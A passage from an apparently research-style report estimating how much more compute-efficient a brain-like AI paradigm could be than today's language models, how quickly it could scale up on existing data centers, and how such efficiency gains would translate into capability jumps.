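Better tuning of today's methods has closed very little of the gap. The best recipe that Kim and colleagues extrapolated performed as well with 200 million tokens, close to what a person has heard by age twenty, as the ordinary recipe does with about a billion. A billion is still one ten-thousandth of ten trillion.

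But children don't learn only from words. They also see, touch and try things, and they can ask when they don't understand. If much of their ability comes from these sources, 35,000 overstates their edge in data. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes goes further, concluding that the brain does not learn by imitating text at all. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language.

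If GPT-6 Astra learned from ten trillion tokens, the brain does about ten times as much computing per word as OpenAI did in training it, which is why the gap is a factor of 35,000 in data but only 3,300 in compute.

Brains and language models also divide their computing very differently between learning and working. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a brain does about 20 times as much computing in growing from a newborn's into a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI forecasting, has suggested that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. On this view, the brain is a network too large for the very little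 training it gets. Byrnes thinks this explains part of the difference but probably not most of it, since the cortex may follow quite different scaling laws from a Transformer.

### Byrnes's claim that one gaming card is enough

Byrnes expects an edge much larger than 3,300. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that something like one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI and run it at human speed. It predicts that training will take 1,000 times less compute than 2022 language models used.

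At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest runs became about 600 times larger between 2022 and 2026. The edge over a 2026 run would then be about 600,000, equivalent to four and a half years of progress. A run 600,000 times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's would take less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. An RTX 4090, the card Byrnes uses as an example, could do that in about seven months at full speed.

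Byrnes gives the reasons in the earlier post on hardware, which starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers it in several steps:

- The brain probably has about 10¹⁴ synapses. The higher figure of 10¹⁵ seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. With a pulse rate nearer the low end as well, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second.
- One FLOP per signal is enough, because on one plausible account a synapse contributes to little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs.
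- A programmer who understands the brain's learning method can run it directly on a chip, without imitating nerve cells. Byrnes guesses that this saves another factor of 100.

Old games consoles are a good analogy for the last step, because they show that simulating a device in full detail can take far more computation than doing what the device does. The Super Nintendo of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's perfectly faithful emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but less exact emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

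Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper bound for running human-level AI. The RTX 4090 manages 8.3 × 10¹³.

That supports the claim about running an AI more strongly than the claim about training one. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a single card 24 years. One card could finish training in seven months only if the true requirement were about 40 times below the upper bound. Most of that reduction would have to come from the factor of 100, which Byrnes acknowledges he does not justify.

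Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card can read 100 gigabytes ten times a second, but that much wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory Byrnes had assumed. Cannell thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. Byrnes still gave a 75% chance that one high-end 2023 gaming computer could run human-level AI at human speed.

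Those odds also apply to a mature technology, about three years after it becomes widely known how to build such an AI. The first version could be far less efficient. If so, part of the edge would come later, from rapid improvements to the new approach's methods, and the initial jump would be smaller.

Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain run on little computation, and will reach human-level AI by using far more computation instead. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus seem to have expected something like this. In early 2023, their median estimate of the computation needed to run human-level AI, five years after its first demonstration, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. If such a system learned for the equivalent of twenty years, it would use only about 5 times less computation than a training run of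 10²⁷ FLOP, an edge equal to seven months of progress. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters had a lower standard for human-level AI in mind, which an enormous language model might meet.

### Why the ratio is not quite an edge

The ratio of 3,300 would be a true efficiency edge only if GPT-6 Astra were exactly as capable as an adult. People still do some tasks better, and the established approach needs more than 10²⁷ FLOP to match them, so the edge on those tasks is above 3,300 and may be infinite.

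On the other hand, a language model knows far more law, medicine and foreign languages than any one person. Byrnes guesses that it stores about 100 times as much language-related knowledge as an adult does. If a model that knew only what one person knows took 100 times less compute, the edge would drop to 33, worth fourteen months. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to remove most of a model's training text without also removing much of its ability.

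Evolution also complicates the comparison. If people are born with knowledge that a machine would have to learn, counting only a childhood's compute understates what it took to produce human abilities. Some researchers think of the brain as a learning method already tuned over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes replies that the design has to fit in a fairly small genome, that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that a small team could probably find the important settings by trial and error. The comparison should include only the part of evolution's work that produced inborn knowledge. If evolution mainly found a good learning method, that work corresponds to research, which isn't counted in a model's training compute either.

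The brain's efficiency is also fixed, while established methods keep getting closer to it. Suppose today's best methods would need 10²⁹ FLOP to match an adult at everything. A new method as efficient as the brain would have about a 300,000-fold edge today. If established methods become four times as efficient over the next year, the edge falls to about 80,000-fold. A method as efficient as the brain therefore causes a smaller jump the later it arrives, unless established methods have stopped improving at the tasks that people still do better.

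### The case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and GPU programming, argues against large sudden gains in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit and concluded that an AI could need far less computing than a brain.

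Cannell starts with the brain's energy use, noting that it performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation, too little for ordinary computing to be reliable. Computers that can run their steps backwards could in theory use less energy, but they would be larger, slower or more fragile. Cannell therefore regards the brain as close to the best available compromise between energy, size and speed.

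Even if this is right, we can infer little from it about an efficiency edge, because a brain could use very little energy per operation while performing many unnecessary operations. Energy is also a small part of the cost of computing, perhaps under a tenth.

Cannell's argument about software is more relevant. Neural circuits have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and separate lineages arrived at similar solutions. Researchers then rediscovered those solutions as artificial neural networks, and chip makers have been tuning their hardware to suit them. A method many orders of magnitude better would have to be a very unusual design that neither evolution nor research had produced, and it would have to run well on chips built for neural networks. Cannell adds that programmers have usually needed only a few years to reach nearly the full performance of each new generation of games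 hardware.

In Cannell's view, even DeepMind's AlphaZero is not a more efficient learner than humans. It surpassed them at Go by training on 5,000 specialized chips and playing far more games than any expert could in a lifetime.

Cannell's estimate of lifetime compute is correspondingly higher. GPUs are good at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but signals in the brain are sparse, so imitating 10¹⁴ of them per second might take 10¹⁶ ordinary FLOP per second. Over 32 years, the brain's computing then comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on whether one counts the signals themselves or the FLOP needed to imitate them. Allowing for the GPU's slow access to memory raises the estimate for training human-level AI to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Compared with 10²⁷ FLOP, that is an edge of between 10 and 1,000 times, worth nine months to 2.3 years.

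When Cannell wrote, GPT-4 was among the largest models, with perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, in the middle of that range. GPT-6 Astra's figure is ten times the top of the range. So even on Cannell's figures, language models are at least ten times less efficient than the brain for any ability that people have and GPT-6 Astra lacks. Cannell also accepts that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to human-level AI and that most of the remaining inefficiency is in software.

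If the brain is efficient, that counts more against Yudkowsky's argument than against Byrnes's. Yudkowsky needs a method that far surpasses the brain, but Byrnes needs only one that matches it, and the more efficient the brain is, the more there is to gain from matching it. Byrnes and Cannell mainly disagree about whether Transformers already use the brain's method. Cannell thinks they have most of it. Byrnes thinks nobody understands the cortex, since neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers and none has produced a useful program. Comparisons with the brain can't settle this disagreement. The brain is proof that an efficient method exists, but we can't tell from it how much that method differs from today's, or whether anyone would find it all at once.

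### How far past the brain software could go

An AI could be more efficient than the human brain. Byrnes expects a gain of about a factor of two from leaving out functions such as smell, and a further gain of unknown size because silicon is much faster than nerve cells. For example, Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to work around slow nerve signals.

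Yudkowsky goes much further, suggesting that a superintelligence could fit a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He also suggested that human researchers might eventually do so on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years. One critic replied that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. Byrnes doubts that the chip's 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge.

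Forethought needed a figure for these limits in its analysis of how big a software intelligence explosion could be. It asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and by how much, then had others review the answers. It calls the resulting estimates especially speculative. In a later discussion, the author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, which leaves more room for very dramatic explosions.

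At a rate of progress of 20-fold a year, each factor of ten in efficiency beyond the brain adds about nine months to a jump. Based on Greenblatt's figure, a method 1,000 times as efficient as the brain would have an edge of about 3.3 million-fold, equal to five years of progress. A method would have to be about three billion times as efficient as the brain to cause the ten-year jump that AI Impacts uses as its threshold.

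## How long a new approach takes to scale up

If both approaches' methods improve equally fast, a 1,000-fold edge equals 2.3 years of progress whether it arrives over ten weeks or five years, but only the ten-week version looks like a jump. To scale a small working version up to full size, developers have to convince themselves that the method works, tune it at each larger size, get enough chips, adapt their software and perhaps their hardware, and wait for the training run to finish. Some of these steps overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. The Transformer's rise from 2017 to 2020 gives a sense of how long the whole process takes.

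### From the Transformer to GPT-3

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. Training on one machine with eight Nvidia chips took 12 hours for the smaller version and three and a half days for the larger one. Less than three years later, OpenAI published GPT-3.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
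|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer, larger version | Google | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | 355 million | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

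Most of the compute figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. The GPT-2 figure is a rough calculation based on *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which reports that GPT-2 was trained on 32 of Google's TPUv3 chips for a week.

Between the first row and the last, compute grew almost 14,000-fold, or about 25-fold a year. (The growth rates, conversions and worked examples in this section are this report's arithmetic unless a source is named.) Compute for the field's largest runs grew much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the ten largest models at any time grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and mid-2020, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Language models caught up with the rest of the field around the time of GPT-3, and growth in compute for the largest ones then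 slowed to about fivefold a year.

The first Transformer used about 1/200 as much training compute as the largest runs of its time, and Transformers took three years to close the gap. This estimate works backward from GPT-3, assuming that the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.2-fold a year. It leaves out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which Epoch AI treats as outliers because they used so much compute to play games against themselves.

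At the same pace, a new method that started at one ten-thousandth of the established approach's scale would need more than five years to match that scale. If it were 1,000 times as efficient, it would overtake the established approach after about 16 months and then take almost four more years to build its full lead. Over those four years, the best models would improve about 1.6 times as fast as usual, so progress would speed up without a sudden jump.

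But nobody was scaling the Transformer as fast as they could. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost over $12 million to train, which large technology companies could have afforded in 2017. Much of the delay probably came from doubt about whether such a large model would be worth the money.

The Transformer beat earlier translation systems without being scaled up. Its smaller version scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, when translating English to German. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 26.4 with about 23 times as much compute. It took another three years for the largest AI models to be Transformers.

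### Proving and tuning the method

Scale-up may start late if small tests don't reveal a new approach's efficiency edge. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, separates improvements that help at any size from those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team reviewed published models and tested improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements of the first kind together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, didn't make training more efficient at that size. When it appeared in 2019, researchers mostly tried it on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious.

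Josephson also counts the Transformer as an improvement that needs a lot of compute, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. That classification seems wrong, or at least too strong. The Transformer's advantage did grow with compute, but it was already obvious in a 12-hour run on eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold edge in even smaller models.

Still, some methods will look worthless in small tests. Tom Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. If so, an outsider might spend years on a method whose advantage doesn't show in the tests they can run, while a leading lab could test it at a larger scale in weeks.

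Developers next have to tune the training settings, because the best settings change with model size. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. They trained the second-largest model with a sixth of the learning rate they used for the smallest, and with four times as much text per update. The seven smaller models together took only 14% as much compute as the largest, so training a series of test models adds little to the compute needed for the final run.

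Mistakes at full size are expensive, though. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left some test material in its training text, and they couldn't afford to train it again. They were also scaling up a method they already knew from GPT-2. The developers of a new learning method would have fewer rules of thumb and might need several attempts at each size.

### Chips and software made for something else

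Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications they need. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

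Today's AI chips are excellent at matrix multiplication, so methods that rely on other operations could be at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the same warning about chips optimized for Transformers and suggests that they could disadvantage text diffusion models. The brain-like methods that Byrnes expects may be at particular risk, because graphics chips handle sparse signals like the brain's badly.

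Poorly suited chips reduce a new method's edge as well as delaying it. Suppose a method needs 1,000 times fewer operations, but existing chips perform those operations at a twentieth of their usual speed. The method then needs only 50 times less chip time, which is worth 1.3 years of progress. The other factor of 20, worth one more year, arrives when somebody writes better software or designs a suitable chip, so the invention causes two smaller steps instead of one large one.

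Better software might come quickly. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that developers would make the new method run fast early on, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of programming could shorten it drastically. AI tools that already speed up research should help too. But software can't overcome every hardware limit, and new hardware takes longer. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, and that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. A leading AI company in 2026 could easily afford a new chip, but waiting years for it would still slow the scale-up.

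### Getting enough computers

Once a method runs well, the wait for computers depends on how many it needs. Epoch AI estimates these lead times for different levels of spending:

| Spending on compute | What it takes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
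| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the scale-up. Developers can sometimes move faster. For example, xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

These delays affect the established approach more than a new one, because the established approach always needs larger clusters, while a new approach is delayed only if it needs more computers than already exist. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total compute was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. Leading labs could keep growing their training runs fivefold a year for only another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. If growth in the largest runs then fell to 2.2-fold a year and methods kept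 improving fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold efficiency edge would be worth 3.2 years of progress instead of 2.3.

### The data centers that already exist

A compute overhang exists when existing computers could run much larger projects than anyone is running with a particular method. A new method can then grow quickly without waiting for new hardware. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that AI had an overhang between 2010 and 2018. Training runs were small compared with the computing power available, so they could grow fast until they reached about 10²² FLOP, at which point developers began to need large dedicated clusters.

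The next paradigm could have a much bigger overhang than the Transformer did. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data center in Epoch AI's records, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% of that capacity goes to useful work, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in 13 days. It could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, in less than a month. The Transformer's developers had no comparable computing capacity. *Foom & Doom 1* similarly argues that companies had to build huge data centers and train many more experts in the five years up to GPT-4, whereas the next paradigm can use the ones that already exist.

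The owners would have to take those computers away from other work, but they would have good reason to. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were becoming more efficient. When a new method also improves the best models, companies want to use it to train larger ones rather than to save money. This wouldn't apply if the method only made existing abilities cheaper, or if customers already had all the AI they wanted.

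The training run itself could still take months. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would have a better model by the same date. Training times are on course to reach that limit around 2027. If a new method is improving quickly, a long run will be out of date before it ends, so developers have reason to keep runs shorter by using more chips at once.

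A leading developer could perhaps repeat a promising result in a month, spend two months on larger test models, and train the full-size model in another three. This six-month total is a guess and assumes existing chips suit the method. With a 10,000-fold starting shortfall and a 1,000-fold edge, the new approach would overtake the old one after about six weeks and gain its full lead over the next four and a half months. That would be much closer to a jump than a scale-up at the Transformer's pace.

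### What an outsider can afford

A new approach may come from a small laboratory that doesn't own a large data center. It can rent one, at least in principle, because most AI compute is probably outside the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI. Greenblatt's 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives a rough idea of what different budgets can buy:

| Budget for one training run | Compute (FLOP) | Edge needed to match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
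|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 3,300 |
| $1 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 670 |
| $30 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| $1 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | None |

A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $670 million. A laboratory with a billion dollars could pay for only one such run, and the remaining third of its money would have to cover staff, experiments and failed attempts.

An outsider might also struggle to get enough chips at once. Epoch AI reports that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months, enough for a run of around 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider that needs results immediately is therefore limited to about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs, whatever its budget. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and in that time a leading developer that hears about the method could run it on its own computers. To get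 and keep a lead over the whole industry, the outsider needs secrecy, a partner with a data center, or a very large efficiency edge.

### When the first version is already big enough

A new approach with a large enough efficiency edge doesn't need to scale up. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training from scratch to adult human level would take maybe a couple of weeks. One gaming GPU might be enough, but researchers would probably use at least ten H100s.

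Byrnes predicts that the new approach will need 1,000 times less compute than 2022 language models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s running at 30% of full speed would take about eleven weeks to do this much computation, and about 55 would take two weeks. Byrnes's earlier post gives an upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for twenty years, which would take ten chips almost eight months, or about 165 chips two weeks. A small company could easily rent that many, so a shortage of chips would not slow the new approach down.

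A system that learns by acting and seeing what happens may be harder to speed up by adding chips. Byrnes assumes that a machine could learn at least 100 times faster than a person, partly by having many copies learn in parallel. At 100 times, twenty years of experience would take about ten weeks, which is still short enough for a jump. A two-week run would need a speedup of about 500.

Greenblatt replies that the first useful version will be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000, so it will need a big cluster. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. Based on Greenblatt's estimate of a human lifetime's compute, training a system 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That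 is less than Grok 4 took, and Colossus 2 could do it in about eight days.

So even on Greenblatt's view, existing computers might be enough for the first version. But it would be only about 3 times as efficient as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, apart from any tasks that language models can't do at all. The rest of the edge would come as researchers improved the method, which Greenblatt thinks would take a while. The faster the new methods improve, the more sudden the change would be. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years.

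### What people outside the laboratory would see

Even steady progress reaches the public in steps, because developers train their largest models only occasionally. In Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs, Google's PaLM (April 2022) used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 (March 2023) used eight times as much. Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) used more than twice as much as GPT-4. The next big increase came with Grok 3 (February 2025), which used seven times as much as Gemini. These steps need not be jumps above the trend, because the trend would have risen during the many months before each one.

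A six-month scale-up could fit between two releases. Suppose a developer releases a model, then adopts a new method with an edge of 1,000, and releases its next model a year later. Ordinary progress would have brought a 20-fold gain in effective compute over that year, so the public sees a 20,000-fold gain in one step. That equals about 3.3 years of ordinary progress, and subtracting the year between releases leaves a jump of 2.3 years. The developer's staff would have seen most of the gain build up over several months as they trained larger and larger test models.

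Secrecy alone can produce a similar surprise, so outsiders would need to know when the company trained the model and how much compute it used. A much better score than other models get with the same compute would suggest a better method, though it could also come from better data.

Developers published the Transformer's progress at nearly every size, so everyone had years to see where it was heading. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence without being released as a product, and perhaps with hardly any use inside the company that makes it. Training would be so cheap that its developers wouldn't need customers to pay for it, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for sale. Byrnes also expects the early work to come from researchers who openly publish small experiments, so the public might be able to read about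 the method years in advance and still not anticipate the full-size system.

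## From a gain in efficiency to a gain in ability

A 400-fold efficiency edge is equivalent to about two years of progress, but how much more the new system could do depends on how quickly ability rises with effective compute. If ability rises slowly, getting two years of progress at once might be a moderate improvement, but if it rises quickly, the same edge could take an AI system from being a mediocre researcher to being better than anyone alive.

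### Standard deviations per tenfold

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Greenblatt measures AI ability in standard deviations of human ability. If ability follows a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above average is better than 84% of people, and a person three above is better than 99.9%. Greenblatt estimates that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold, though the estimate is very uncertain.

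The estimate is based mainly on exam scores. Greenblatt converted the percentile scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and compared them. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. It had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain was 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation at each step in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. Each step probably took about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

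Brain size suggests a much steeper relationship. A brain 12% larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and it takes about 20 such steps to make a brain ten times larger. That implies 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in brain size. But a developer with ten times the compute would make the model only about three times larger and use the rest to train on more data, which halves the figure to 3. The calculation also extends a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain, and age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ. Greenblatt gives the calculation little weight, but it raises the estimate slightly and is one reason to think 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase is conceivable near human level.

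The figure of 1.2 applies to AI that can already automate AI research. Greenblatt thinks the gain at today's level is probably substantially lower. The 1.2 figure also assumes that developers use part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

### What a 400-fold edge buys

At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain in efficiency, a 400-fold edge (2.6 orders of magnitude) raises ability by about 3 standard deviations. It also allows 17 times as many copies to run 1.8 times as fast. (Conversions in this section are this report's own arithmetic unless a source is named.) Greenblatt guesses that the best few researchers at an AI company are also 3 standard deviations above its median employee. On that guess, a 400-fold edge would raise a system that did research as well as the median employee to the level of the best few researchers.

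If each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 5 standard deviations of ability, the same edge adds 13. Greenblatt suspects that human ability extends only 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, so there would be no human to compare such a system with.

Near the top of a profession, even 3 standard deviations may be too many. In Greenblatt's alternative model, each tenfold gain improves an AI's rank 20-fold. A 400-fold edge then takes a system from about 2,400th best to best, a gain of only about 2 standard deviations in a profession of two million people. Greenblatt thinks this model may work better around the level of top humans but predicts progress that is too slow beyond it.

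A steeper relationship between effective compute and ability also speeds up the established approach. If that approach's effective compute grows 20-fold a year, its ability rises by about 1.6 standard deviations a year when each tenfold increase adds 1.2, and by 6.5 when each adds 5. The new paradigm's edge is worth two years of progress in both cases. But in the steeper case, language models would go from the level of a median employee to that of the best researcher in under six months without any new paradigm, so a sudden leap past human ability would be weak evidence that somebody had found a new method.

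### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, both people and programs have precise Elo ratings, which are based on their results. A lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, plots AlphaGo Zero's rating over a three-day training run. From that graph, Greenblatt estimates that the rating was 2400 at hour 15, around the level of the 1,000th best human, and 4000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human.

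If 100,000 people play Go seriously, the 1,000th best is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best about 4.3, a gap of 1.9 before rounding. Forty hours uses 2.7 times as much compute as fifteen, or 0.43 orders of magnitude more. Dividing the gap by this gives about 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. With a million players, the figure would be about 3.9.

Comparing two points in one training run exaggerates how fast ability rises with compute, because a large network learns slowly at first. A smaller network would probably have played better than AlphaGo Zero did at hour 15, given the same compute. A developer who chose the best network for each compute budget would start from a higher rating and see it rise more slowly.

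Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that slower rise for Hex, a simpler board game. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method. Each run followed an S-shaped curve, but the best rating at each level of compute rose steadily, by 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 points in 0.43 orders of magnitude, or 3,750 points per tenfold increase, which is more than seven times as steep. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found an even slower rise for Connect Four and Pentago, about 220 points per tenfold increase.

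At the Hex rate, gaining 1,600 points would take 3.2 orders of magnitude, which works out to about 0.6 standard deviations per tenfold increase. This is only a rough check because Go is a much harder game, but it shows that a single run is weak evidence.

Greenblatt also mentions the learning rate. Developers lower it late in training, which often produces a quick improvement. That probably doesn't explain this rise, because Silver and colleagues first lowered the learning rate after 400,000 of 700,000 updates, or around hour 41 if the updates came at a steady pace.

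Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold gain in efficiency improves ability at Go by 2 to 4 standard deviations, or perhaps nearer 1 if the program isn't allowed to search ahead. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

The choice of slope also determines how large an edge we infer from a gain in ability. Two changes to AlphaGo's network design together added about 1,200 points. That gain is equivalent to doubling the compute if each tenfold increase in compute adds 3,750 points, but to multiplying it by 250 if each tenfold increase adds 500.

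### Professional work responds less

Added compute may improve performance more on exams and games than in ordinary work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a second experiment, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each tenfold increase in the models' compute cut the participants' working time by about 6%, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the models did analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase raised the models' grades by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. This gain is roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the participants' grades, a quarter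 of Greenblatt's figure. Grades for a single piece of work are noisy, which makes the gain look smaller in these units, but the gap from Greenblatt's figure is still large.

People working with the models got an average grade of about 4.35, however good the model was. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best ones worse, lowering the grade from 5 or 6 to about 4.3. If effective compute acts like training compute here, a 400-fold edge would raise the AI's own grade by about 1.3 points, up to the top of the scale, but wouldn't raise the grade of a person using it. Merali's participants used chatbots with little access to tools, so today's agents might show a larger effect.

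### When nobody has to check the work

The value of an AI can rise suddenly even if its error rate falls smoothly. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, and checking an AI's version takes one. If the AI gets 5% of jobs wrong and the customer will tolerate at most 1%, somebody has to check every job, so each worker can handle four times as many as before. Cutting the error rate to 2% barely changes this. Once it falls below 1%, the checking can stop, and the number of jobs completed no longer depends on how many people are available to check them.

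An efficiency edge could push many jobs over such a threshold at once, depending on how fast errors fall. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI work from people with experience of the job. The share of work that wasn't usable without edits halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, a jump equal to two years of progress would cut failures by 40–45%. That would end the need for checking only in jobs where the AI's failure rate was already less than about twice what customers allow. Cutting failures from 5% to 1% would take five to six and a half years of progress.

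Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI improves gradually and on many tasks at once. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. But they used GPT-4 to choose tasks where AI was likely to help, which may have left out tasks that AI fails at now but will suddenly become able to do.

They also found that larger models were better mainly at short tasks, while newer models were better at both short and long tasks. Effective compute treats extra size and better methods as interchangeable, but these results suggest that better methods may help more than extra size on long tasks.

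### Are sudden abilities real?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these might be a mirage caused by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the dispute. All-or-nothing scoring can make a steady improvement in skill look like a sudden jump. If a ten-word answer counts only when every word is right, a model that gets each word right 70% of the time succeeds on 3% of answers. At 90% per word it succeeds on 35% of answers, and at 99% it succeeds on 90%.

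The scoring explains only some of the reported cases. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that changing the metric doesn't remove this threshold.

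The best recent explanation partly supports both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a general method and others had not, with few in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average rose much more smoothly because the chance of success grew gradually.

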